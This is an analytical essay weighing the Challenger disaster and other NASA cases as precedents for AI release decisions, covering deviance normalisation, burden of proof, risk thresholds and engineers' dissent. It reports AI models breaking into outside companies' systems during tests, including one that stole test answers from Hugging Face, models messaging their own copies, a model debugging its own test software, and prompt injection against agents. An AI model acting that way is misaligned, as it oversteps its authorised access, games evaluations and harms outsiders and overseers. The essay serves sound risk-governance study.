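Outside reviewers see more than the public does, but how much more varies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covered the February 2026 Risk Report. Its reviewers had read five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered the August report and relied only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could veto or redact that review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

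Outsiders cannot see some failures until the company reports them. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not run on conversations with its contractors until April 2026, by which time there had been 133 million. The public learned of this from the August Risk Report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers of the earlier system cards would have known that the filters existed but could not have found out where they were off.

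After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, Representative Greg Casar asked the company for the logs and for details of other incidents. In a follow-up letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of his questions. One of his questions was how often in the past year a model used inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised computing environment.

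## The case for and against Challenger as a precedent for AI

A count like the one Casar asked for would help show whether AI companies are growing used to warning signs, as NASA did with damaged O-rings. Several writers believe they are. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, and openly acknowledge its weak points.

### Four mechanisms from three accidents

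Barkett and colleagues study Challenger alongside two other accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and part of the reactor core melted. The operators had long worked around small faults without reporting them, and that day they could not tell from their instruments what the reactor was doing. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing's own employees had done much of the safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

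From these accidents and earlier research on organisations, Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms that they also see at AI developers.

| Mechanism | In the earlier accidents | At AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's slipping schedule; Boeing's rivalry with Airbus | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles that landed safely with eroded O-rings | Good test scores and releases without visible harm |
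| Structural secrecy | Unreported workarounds at Three Mile Island | Safety concerns that may not reach the people deciding on a release |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing staff certifying Boeing's aircraft | Developers that write, apply and enforce their own rules |

Their central claim is that a company can complete all its safety procedures and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens within those procedures. Vaughan made much the same claim about NASA's readiness reviews.

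Some of the mechanisms fit AI companies better than others. Production pressure is the best documented, since Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its unilateral commitment. As evidence of structural secrecy, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who resigned and accused their employers of putting products first. Those resignations show that people disagreed, but they don't show that warnings failed to reach company leaders. Oversight of AI can hardly have eroded, because there was almost none to begin with. It grew in 2026, when the White House in effect began to require safety tests before a wide release, according to Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member.

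Past success is weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for the shuttle. NASA flew the same basic design each time, so a safe flight was some evidence about the next one. A new AI model may be able to do things its predecessor could not, so the predecessor's clean record is a poor guide to the new model's safety.

### Other uses of the comparison

Writers on AI risk were citing Challenger by 2023. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) asked whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks, was "clear for launch". His principle is that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone may ignore it. He suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a crude upper limit for a risk to all of humanity. Even that limit is loose,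 because a one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths.

Price was defending scientists who warn about AI against a dismissive editorial in *Nature*. His argument is a good reason to listen to such warnings, but it gives a company little help in deciding whether a particular model is ready for release. He conceded that Thiokol's engineers had clearer expertise on their seals than anyone has on future AI, and that NASA had institutions whose job was to judge the engineers' advice.

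The 2026 essay *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* compares the erosion that NASA accepted with testing gaps that Anthropic has accepted. Its main example is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February. Under time pressure, the company had used the model to debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic disclosed this, acknowledged that a misaligned model could interfere with its own tests, and said it was monitoring the risk. According to the essay, nobody independently checked the affected software.

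An AI developer that releases a model despite a documented gap in testing resembles NASA, which launched Challenger despite documented erosion of the O-rings. But the erosion was evidence of damage, while a gap in testing is a lack of evidence. Columbia is a closer comparison, because NASA never photographed the shuttle's damaged wing in orbit. In both cases managers had no bad news partly because nobody had looked for it.

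The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies the idea of normalization of deviance to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing the web or running code. An attacker can hide instructions in text the agent reads, and the agent may follow them. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes Rehberger's argument that companies drop human checks because nothing went wrong last time. Rehberger writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

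This is the most convincing comparison, because specialists agree the weakness exists and companies give agents more power anyway. Past success is even weaker evidence here than it was at NASA, since an attacker can wait until an agent controls something worth stealing. But Rehberger describes people who relax their safeguards, and they are more like the firefighters who skipped safety checks than Vaughan's engineers.

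### Measuring a deviation

Engineers could measure how deeply an O-ring had burned, and the design allowed no burning. AI developers often have no such specification. For example, nobody has established how much a model must cheat in tests before that should block its release. Without an agreed norm, it is hard to show that a company has drifted away from one.

Barkett and colleagues accept that AI failures are harder to measure, and argue that this makes matters worse because people cannot correct what they cannot see. That is a good reason to worry about AI, but it does not make Challenger a better precedent. Vaughan could trace how the erosion limit changed only because engineers had written each figure down.

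The objection exaggerates the contrast. Boisjoly had measurements but still could not turn them into a probability of disaster. Some AI failures are also easy to define, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which a model broke into another organisation's systems, or about one per 47,000 runs.

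The danger may be hard to define, but developers sometimes also make their existing definitions vaguer. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that accelerates AI research used to give the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The later version refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement said it had sharpened its capability levels.

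### Taking a launch back

Nobody could shut down Challenger's boosters once they were burning, but many AI releases are easier to stop. A company that runs a model on its own computers can first offer it to a few customers, much as Anthropic began with a small group for Claude Mythos Preview, then watch what happens and restrict or withdraw it if necessary. If companies can learn from small mistakes this way, demanding NASA's level of certainty before every release would delay useful products and prevent little harm.

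Withdrawing a model doesn't work once the developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it up, because anyone can copy them and the developer cannot get the copies back. The same is true if someone steals the weights. Withdrawing a model also doesn't undo the harm it has already done.

Staged release also works only if somebody acts on what the early stages reveal. The shuttle programme was itself staged, since NASA could inspect the boosters and stop after any flight. NASA kept flying despite plenty of early evidence of erosion, so an AI company needs to decide in advance which results would make it stop. Barkett and colleagues add that a company using staged release repeats NASA's mistake if a model moves to the next stage by default.

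### The cost of waiting

Postponing Challenger would have disrupted NASA's schedule, but no rival was waiting to fly the same mission first. An AI company that waits may lose customers to a competitor or, as Anthropic argues, leave the field to a less careful one. Barkett and colleagues treat commercial pressure as a cause of bad decisions, but a manager facing a careless rival might reasonably release the model.

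Like OpenAI, Anthropic wrote this reasoning into its policy. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company argued that if another developer already had the same dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, its own model would add little risk. NASA managers could not have used a similar argument to defend a leaking joint, even if another organization had been flying a worse one.

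The argument is reasonable for some kinds of misuse, because a criminal who can already use one dangerous model gains less from a second. It is much weaker when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour, because a model that breaks into a hospital's computers does new damage regardless of what rival models can do.

Rivalry therefore makes NASA's example less useful as advice, because an AI company loses more by waiting than NASA did. It also makes the example more worrying, because schedule pressure distorted NASA's judgement even though no competitor was about to overtake it.

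The essay on Apollo describes an organisation that stopped during a race. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a test on the launch pad. NASA halted Apollo for twenty months and redesigned the capsule, although the Soviet Union was also trying to reach the Moon. The essay credits this pause for the programme's later success, but a single case can't prove that. NASA also had public funding and no customers to lose. Apollo was also less orderly than the essay suggests. In 1968, with the lunar module running late, NASA sent Apollo 8 around the Moon before a crew had flown the module in Earth orbit.

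AI companies have shown that they can pause for shorter periods. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it stopped its higher-risk training exercises on unreleased models for several weeks that summer. OpenAI also held back its largest training run. Neither company waited for its rivals to agree. Anthropic distinguishes such decisions from an industry-wide slowdown, which it says would require coordination between companies and governments. A pause of several weeks is weak evidence that any company would stop for twenty months on its own.

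### Disasters that everyone remembers

Barkett and colleagues chose their three accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases can show how the mechanisms work but not how often those mechanisms lead to failure. An organisation with the same pressures and secrecy but no accident does not get a public inquiry.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one risky organisation in 100 has a disaster, and that all four mechanisms are present in 90 per cent of organisations that have a disaster and 80 per cent of those that do not. Finding all four at an AI company would then raise the estimated chance of disaster from 1 per cent to only about 1.1 per cent.

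Barkett and colleagues also cite the review by Sedlar and colleagues as evidence that the mechanisms appear in every industry. If so, their presence doesn't show whether a company is dangerous or safe. The comparison with Challenger can help a developer decide where to look for trouble, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

AI companies have an advantage over NASA in 1986 because they can read about Challenger. Many employ large safety teams, and their staff discuss these risks openly. Barkett and colleagues concede this but doubt that awareness is enough. The loss of Columbia in 2003 supports their doubt, since by then NASA had been through the Rogers Commission's reforms and Vaughan's book had been in print for seven years.

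### Harm before a release

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, the models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model that the company had never intended to release. A release review would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI had not planned to hold one for that model.

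Anthropic reported its own three incidents on 30 July. An outside testing partner had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet, and Claude had been told it had no internet access. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

These events seriously weaken the view that the release decision is the AI counterpart of a launch. Toner argues that rules tied to release dates overlook the most advanced models, which companies use internally first. She proposes running the usual pre-release tests on a company's best internal models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. She also notes that governments oversee the work inside laboratories that handle dangerous germs, as well as the products those laboratories sell.

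OpenAI ran its tests without many of the safeguards used in ChatGPT, partly because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. When it later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack its infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the models might have reached a level at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause development. OpenAI's policy may therefore have included a check before release that did not stop the tests.

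The incident weakens the case for a gate at release, but it strengthens other parts of the comparison with Challenger. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw a model reach the internet and leave messages for other copies of itself, neither of which was allowed. In early July, activity of this kind caused an outage. Security staff repaired the affected system and testing resumed, but the leaders handling the outage did not know how significant the earlier behaviour was. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. The leaders' incomplete knowledge is better evidence of structural secrecy than the resignations that Barkett and colleagues cite, and it resembles the Rogers Commission's account of a warning that did not reach the senior people who needed it.

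Anthropic's incidents also offer some support for Vaughan's explanation. The company attributed them partly to its models' habits of explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet and acting recklessly to finish a task, both of which it had described in the system cards of earlier models. It found that staff reviewing its training exercises had sometimes dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms, which left flawed exercises in use for longer. That looks like people getting used to a known problem. But Anthropic had frozen changes to those exercises for about a month in the spring to repair them, so it was not simply accepting the flaws.

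If a test can harm outsiders, the decision to start or resume it should have its own readiness review. The Apollo 1 fire happened during a test, with no launch planned that day.

### Known hazards and speculative ones

In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of model performance), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) want AI developers to learn from Challenger, but they reject much of what writers on catastrophic AI risk take from it. They think AI is not too new or too hard to assess for ordinary safety science. An accident can happen even when every part works as specified, so a system can be unsafe even if its model scores well on a safety test. They want developers to study the whole system, including deadlines, incentives and the people who use the product.

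They reject questions about risk "from AI" itself, or from inventions that do not exist yet, especially when such questions draw attention away from systems already in use. One of their examples is a healthcare model that used past spending to estimate how ill patients were. Because the American health system spent less on Black patients, the model underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but had not noticed that their measure would introduce it.

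This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the warnings about Challenger's rubber seals as a direct precedent for warnings about human extinction from AI. Thiokol's engineers could name the part that might fail, the conditions in which it would fail and what would happen next, but warnings about a future superintelligence usually include none of that detail.

But Kroll and colleagues define a hazard as a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet done so, so their approach must also cover some events that nobody has seen. They distinguish hazards from speculation by how clearly someone can describe the path to harm. After the summer of 2026, the path by which a model escapes a test and attacks another company is no longer speculative. The path from there to a global catastrophe is still speculative, and Challenger is not evidence of how likely such a catastrophe is.

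### Do the rules follow evidence or rivals?

Barkett and colleagues admit that what they see at AI companies could also be ordinary learning. A developer that loosens a rule may have grown careless, or it may have found that the rule did no good. To tell the difference, they propose that researchers collect every version of each safety framework, mark each change as stricter or looser, and place the changes on a timeline with safety incidents and competitors' moves. If companies are learning, the changes should follow new safety information, and thresholds should become more precise or stricter. If deviance is becoming normal, the changes should follow competitors' moves, and the language should become more permissive.

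Zhu compared successive versions of frameworks from seven developers to see whether their commitments had become weaker or stronger. About 75 per cent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The companies' own accounts of their revisions did not make clear 70 per cent of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened them.

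That supports the prediction of more permissive language, but less firmly than the 75 per cent figure alone would. Developers also added 173 commitments, a third of them in one revision by Meta. If these additions count as strengthenings, just under half of all changes are weakenings. Language models did much of the coding, and no person other than Zhu checked it independently. Zhu also thanks Barkett for early discussions, so the two projects are not entirely separate.

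Zhu did not compare the dates of revisions with rivals' releases, so the main part of the test remains undone. It will be hard to do well because many revisions could closely follow a release by chance. If competitors release an important model every three weeks on average, at irregular intervals, a revision on a randomly chosen date would have about a 76 per cent chance of coming within 30 days after a release. Researchers would need to decide beforehand which releases matter and check whether revisions follow them more often than chance would predict. Some events would also be hard to classify, because a rival's release of a dangerous model without incident both adds competitive pressure and provides safety information.

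The known cases are mixed. Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026 and cited competition. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their rules for testing, as the learning explanation predicts. It would be more revealing to check whether companies tend to rewrite a threshold just as their own models approach it, as Anthropic did with its threshold for automated research.

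How much AI developers can learn from Challenger depends on three disputed questions. The first is who must supply the evidence when nobody can measure the danger the way engineers measured an O-ring. The second is what should happen when an employee objects to a decision that managers are ready to approve. The third is whether anyone without a stake in the release should be able to stop it while competitors carry on.

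## Burden of proof: must a launch be shown safe or shown unsafe?

Managers deciding whether to launch with incomplete evidence can follow one of two rules. The permissive rule is to launch unless someone shows that the launch is dangerous. The cautious rule is to wait until someone shows that the launch is safe to a stated standard, such as a chance of disaster below 1 in 50. NASA's readiness reviews are supposed to follow the cautious rule, but by Lund's account, his engineers had to show on the eve of Challenger's launch that it was dangerous.

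### The same evidence, opposite decisions

With good enough evidence, the choice of rule makes no difference. Suppose NASA accepts a risk of up to 2 per cent, and its analysts can narrow the true risk to a range. Under either rule, managers stop the launch if the whole range lies above 2 per cent and go ahead if it all lies below. But if the range runs from below 2 per cent to above it, the analysts have shown neither danger nor safety, so managers launch under the permissive rule and wait under the cautious one.

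After the Challenger accident, the National Research Council's committee gave an illustrative 90 per cent interval of 1 to 12 per cent for the risk of losing a field joint in the cold. If the limit on acceptable risk had been 2 per cent, managers with that calculation could have reached either decision, depending only on whether they had to show that the launch was safe or that it was unsafe.

The rule also affects who has a reason to look for evidence. Under the permissive rule, people who want to launch have nothing to gain from another test, because it can only turn up a reason to stop. Under the cautious rule, they may need the test to launch. This helps explain why Columbia's managers felt no need for a photograph of the wing.

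Neither rule is much use unless it specifies how much risk is acceptable. "Safe" could mean a risk of 1 in 10 or 1 in a million, and managers who never say which can use almost any evidence to satisfy a rule that a launch must be shown safe.

### What 24 safe flights could prove

Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. Suppose that every flight had the same probability p of ending in disaster, whatever had happened on the others. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − p)^24. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance at 5 per cent:

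(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

At 95 per cent confidence, the record therefore excludes only failure rates above about 12 per cent. At any higher rate, a run this long without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. The record is consistent with both a rate of 1 in 10 and the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, which Feynman attacked. Someone following the permissive rule could fairly say that nothing in the record showed danger, but a defender of the cautious rule could reply that the record had not ruled out a level of risk astronauts would refuse to accept.

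Dividing three by the number of trials without a failure gives roughly the highest failure rate that the record does not rule out. By 2003 the shuttle had made 87 safe flights since Challenger, which ruled out only failure rates above about 3.4 per cent.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites several far stricter limits set in other industries. The table shows how long a clean record would have to be to show, by itself, that a system meets such limits. It includes the working engineers' estimate for the shuttle for comparison.

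| Risk to demonstrate | Where the figure comes from | Clean record needed at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 per flight | Working engineers' estimate for the shuttle | 299 flights |
| 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | British nuclear power: a higher risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable | About 30,000 plant-years |
| 1 in a million per plant-year | British nuclear power: a lower risk is broadly acceptable | About 3 million plant-years |
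| 1 in a billion per flight-hour | US aviation: failures that prevent safe flight and landing | About 3 billion flight-hours |

At the 1985 rate of nine flights a year, the shuttle would have needed 33 years without an accident to meet even the loosest of these safety standards. Nobody could wait for an airliner to fly three billion hours before letting it carry passengers, so aircraft engineers argue from tests of individual parts, from backups, and from calculations of how often several parts would fail together. The cautious rule therefore requires a good argument for safety, and a clean record is usually a small part of that argument.

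### Why earlier AI models prove even less

The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from one trial to the next. Cold joints changed the risk for Challenger, and AI developers deliberately change it whenever they release a more capable model.

Suppose a company has released ten models without a catastrophe. Even if all ten were alike, that record would rule out only failure rates above 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the next model has dangerous capabilities that only the last two had, only those two releases count as evidence, and the limit rises to 78 per cent. If none of the earlier models had those capabilities, the record doesn't rule out any failure rate.

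The company might answer that each model has had millions of conversations, a much longer record than ten releases. That record is good evidence of how often ordinary conversations with those models go badly wrong, but poor evidence about a new ability or about what happens when a model first gets access to important systems.

Anthropic's argument still relies partly on earlier models. Its August 2026 Risk Report gives four reasons for thinking it very unlikely that its models have severe misalignment that runs through all their behaviour and has gone unnoticed: its experience with previous models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way it trained these particular models, and its assessment of their alignment. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which weakens the first reason.

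Each of the four reasons alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can together make a strong case, but only if no single problem would undermine them all. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could mislead both its own assessors and those who had assessed its predecessors.

### Artemis II and the damaged heat shield

NASA faced the same choice of rules before it sent four astronauts around the Moon. In 2022, the uncrewed Artemis I mission sent an Orion capsule to the Moon and back, and it returned with divots and cracks in its heat shield. The shield's material, Avcoat, should char and wear away gradually, but chunks of it had come off. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024), in *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit*, also reported unexpected melting and erosion in the bolts between the crew module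 and the service module. At that point, engineers were still considering whether to redesign the shield or change the capsule's path home.

They traced the damage to gas trapped inside the Avcoat. On Artemis I the capsule had made a skip entry, dipping into the atmosphere and rising again before its final descent. According to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*, this path contributed heavily to the pressure build-up, and the more permeable parts of the shield had not lost material in the same way. NASA kept a similar shield for Artemis II and changed the entry path.

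Engineers also examined a worst case, described in the space newsletter Moon Monday, in which large chunks of the shield came away entirely from the composite base beneath it. This analysis mattered because it didn't depend on the engineers having found the right cause. Behind the Black's *Isaacman okays flying Artemis-2 manned, despite heat shield questions* describes how an account of NASA's analysis somewhat eased the fears of a writer who had strongly opposed a crewed flight.

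Other critics were not persuaded. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield expert, called the plan "crazy" in a CNN feature carried by KEYT. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, he writes that NASA's new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, opened a meeting with him in January 2026 by saying the decision was final. Pope told Scientific American that the risk of a heat-shield failure was between one in five and one in 50. He objected that NASA had neither changed the material nor tested it again on an uncrewed mission.

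At the readiness review in March 2026, nobody dissented. The crew joined from Houston to hear how managers had assessed the shield, and Glaze said afterwards that everyone agreed it was a good one. Wattles reports in *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch* that NASA had put the chance of losing Orion on Artemis I at 1 in 125, but gave no figure for the crewed flight. Honeycutt said of these figures, "I'm not sure we understand what they mean in reality."

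NASA came much closer to the cautious rule than it had in 1986. Its engineers had found a probable cause, changed the condition that seemed to produce the damage, and tested their explanation on the ground. In 1986, Thiokol's managers had approved a launch in conditions further from past experience than those of any earlier launch. But NASA never said how much risk to the crew it would accept, so an outsider who believed Pope's most favourable estimate could not tell whether 1 in 50 would have been good enough.

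Artemis II splashed down on 10 April. The commander, Reid Wiseman, saw a little char loss around the edge of the heat shield, according to *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*. NASA's initial inspections found far less damage than on Artemis I, with fewer and smaller pieces missing. This result matched the ground tests.

The crew's safe return does little to settle the argument. Even at Pope's worst estimate, they had an 80 per cent chance of a sound heat shield, and he had predicted that the mission would probably succeed. The condition of the shield is much better evidence, because NASA's explanation implied that the new path would cause less damage. Inspectors could have found that explanation wrong even though the crew survived.

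### Thresholds and the May 2025 decision

An AI developer that has to write a safety case bears the burden of proof, because it must argue that its model is safe enough. That duty begins when the model reaches a capability threshold. A developer whose model is clearly below the threshold has little to prove, so it matters a great deal what the developer does when tests don't show whether the model has reached it.

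In principle, developers could use limits on risk instead. A company might refuse any release that raised the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a stated amount. Koessler and colleagues think such limits are more principled because they concern the harm people care about. But estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, so they recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous, and mainly test for those capabilities. They also warn that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates.

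In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The company's policy required stricter protections for more dangerous capabilities. A model needed Level 3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 was that capable. But the model clearly outperformed its predecessor on related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

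Under the permissive rule, the company could have kept its older protections, since nobody had shown that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. Instead, it adopted new ones and reserved the right to remove them if further tests showed that the model had not crossed it. Until then, the uncertainty was a reason to keep them.

This precaution had fairly minor drawbacks. The main protection was a set of filters that checked requests and answers and blocked a narrow range of harmful information. The filters also blocked some legitimate requests and used more computing power, but they did not keep the model off the market. Anthropic had begun preparing them after testing its previous model, so that they would be ready before it needed them. Thiokol's engineers had no comparable safeguard to offer and could only ask NASA to delay the launch.

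The precaution looks sensible in hindsight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a critic that the company had since seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and had blocked possible attempts to use them for bioweapons (quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz, 2026). He was defending his company's record, and did not say that any of this involved Opus 4.

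Anthropic was more confident about the next level up, stating that Opus 4 did not need Level 4. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that the company's policy at the time did not publicly define that level. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define Level 4 by the time it reached Level 3. A spokesperson said the 2023 policy was outdated. Outsiders therefore had no published description of the protections Anthropic had ruled out.

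The company has also been less cautious with its threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Under the company's reasoning in May 2025, that plausibility would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed. A security writer's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that models were scoring near the maximum on the best task-based tests for this risk. Those tests can no longer show that a model falls short of the threshold.

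### Low risk as a best guess

METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment chapter shows that a best guess of low risk can fall far short of demonstrating it. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low, but they called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

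The permissive rule would allow a release after this review, which reports no high risk. Under the cautious rule, the answer depends on why the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. Limited ability is a sound reason, because a model that cannot carry out a plan is safe whatever its aims. But this reason weakens as models become more capable, and the developer then has to rely on the safeguards and training that METR found less convincing.

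The doubt about detection matters even more, because the same published result can leave very different levels of risk. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned, and that an assessment always clears a safe model. If the assessment catches nine dangerous models in ten, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If it catches only two in ten, a clean result lowers it to about 8 per cent, which is hardly better than no assessment.

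Anthropic's own ratings give this doubt some support. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned actions very low but not fully negligible. In March, METR (2026) questioned how strong the reasoning in a later sabotage report was and how sensitive its alignment assessment was. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, after models had broken into outside systems. It also raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons after discovering that some filters had been off for eleven months. Raising a rating after something has gone wrong, as Anthropic did in both cases, is better than ignoring bad news, but an assessment should ideally find the problem first.

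### The cost of waiting for proof

Critics of the cautious rule object that nobody can prove an AI model safe. Testers can always miss something, so a developer that waits for certainty will never release anything. Meanwhile, people go without a useful product, and less careful rivals may move ahead. Amodei argues in the same reply that Anthropic can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. Gathering more evidence also has drawbacks. Before Artemis II, NASA decided against another full fuelling rehearsal, partly because each one causes slight wear to the rocket's tanks and partly because it did not want to lose any days in the April launch window.

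The objection applies only to a rule that demands certainty, and the cautious rule need not demand it. British nuclear regulators call a risk above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. Between the two, they expect operators to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, taking cost into account. A developer could likewise state how much risk it will accept and how confident it must be that the risk is no higher.

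The choice of standard should take into account what would be lost by waiting. Estimates by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley imply that waiting for mild weather would have cut the risk of a catastrophic joint failure on Challenger by about 11 percentage points. Waiting was therefore worthwhile if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad as the delay, which it clearly was. An AI company may lose more from a delay than NASA would have, and it gains safety only if it uses the time to test the model or improve its protections. These differences can justify loosening the standard for some releases, but not dropping it.

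Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the best claim to set such limits, because the public bears much of the risk. Whoever sets the limits should do so early. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that established risk management sets the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone analyses the risk. A company that waits for the test results can choose a standard that its model already meets. An early standard also gives a worried engineer a definite claim to dispute, which Boisjoly lacked when he was asked to quantify the danger from the cold.

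## Dissent: what happens to an objection once it is raised

Boisjoly and his colleagues objected to Challenger's launch the night before, but Thiokol's managers overruled them after half an hour of private discussion. Nobody had to send the engineers' reasons to anyone above Marshall, and the engineers had no set procedure for taking the matter further, two problems that urging them to speak more freely would not have fixed.

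### NASA's formal dissent process

NASA has since written such a procedure. *NPR 7120.5F*, the agency's rules for managing spaceflight programmes, gives team members three choices when assessing a decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. NASA's (2023) slides for its Goddard center reserve formal dissent for disagreements important enough for higher managers to review promptly.

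If there is time, the process has four steps:

1. The dissenter and the people she disagrees with write a joint statement. It covers the facts they both accept, each position with its reasons and consequences, and their recommendations. Both sides must approve the text.
2. They send the statement to the next level of management and notify the level above that.
3. Management puts its decision in writing, gives it to the dissenter and adds it to the programme's records.
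4. If the dissenter is not satisfied, she can appeal one level at a time, up to NASA's Administrator.

In an emergency, the two sides can argue their cases orally and write them up afterwards, provided that every affected organisation takes part and the second level of management up knows in advance. NASA sets no deadline in hours or days, and says only that teams should pass unresolved issues up quickly. A center director who thinks this is too slow can ask for a faster route to the top.

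The joint statement is the best part of the design. Mulloy conceded only after the Challenger accident that the O-ring tests at 30 °F had not used an actual joint. If the two sides had drafted a list of agreed facts the night before the launch, they would have had a good chance of noticing this. A dissenter who must approve the text can also stop a manager from omitting or playing down her doubts in a summary, as happened with the doubts of the engineers who studied the damage to Columbia.

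But the process starts only if somebody chooses the third option, formal dissent, and NASA requires no record of people who disagree and go along. Ben Powers, the Marshall engineer who backed Thiokol's original advice, told his boss but took the matter no further. Under today's rules he could have taken his view at least two levels higher, but he would have had to decide that the matter was serious enough. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, which dates from when the agency still called a formal dissent a "dissenting opinion", says that submitting one "is a big deal". That wording keeps out trivial complaints, but it could also discourage a junior engineer with a half-formed worry.

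A formal dissent doesn't necessarily stop work, either. When a programme manager and a technical authority disagree, NASA wants them to settle the matter before anyone acts, "whenever possible". But if the manager thinks it best for the programme, he may proceed at risk while the dispute continues, as long as the next level up knows. This is sensible for a choice of paint or software, because the programme can change course if the dissenter wins, but a launch can't be undone. When lives are at stake, NASA also requires formal consent from the people taking the risk, or their representatives; Challenger's crew never heard about the advice not to launch below 53 °F.

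### STS-119: a valve, three reviews and a delay

An objection can stop a launch without a formal dissent if the people running the review ask for objections and accept the answer. *Getting to “Yes”* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) describes a 2009 case in which they did both.

In November 2008, as the shuttle Endeavour climbed towards orbit, flight controllers noticed an unexpected increase in the flow of hydrogen from one of its main engines. Each engine had a valve that helped keep the fuel tank at the right pressure. After the flight, an X-ray led inspectors to a broken poppet, the tapered plug that moves inside the valve. A fragment had come off, which had never happened in flight before. In the worst case, a fragment could rupture a hydrogen line and destroy the vehicle. NASA had only twelve certified valves, and nobody had made new ones for years.

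The next flight, Discovery's STS-119, was due to launch on 19 February 2009. At the flight readiness review on 3 February, engineers from the Johnson Space Center said they did not understand the flow around the valve well enough to estimate how likely another break was. NASA postponed the launch by three days and ordered tests at three sites to determine whether a fragment would puncture the line.

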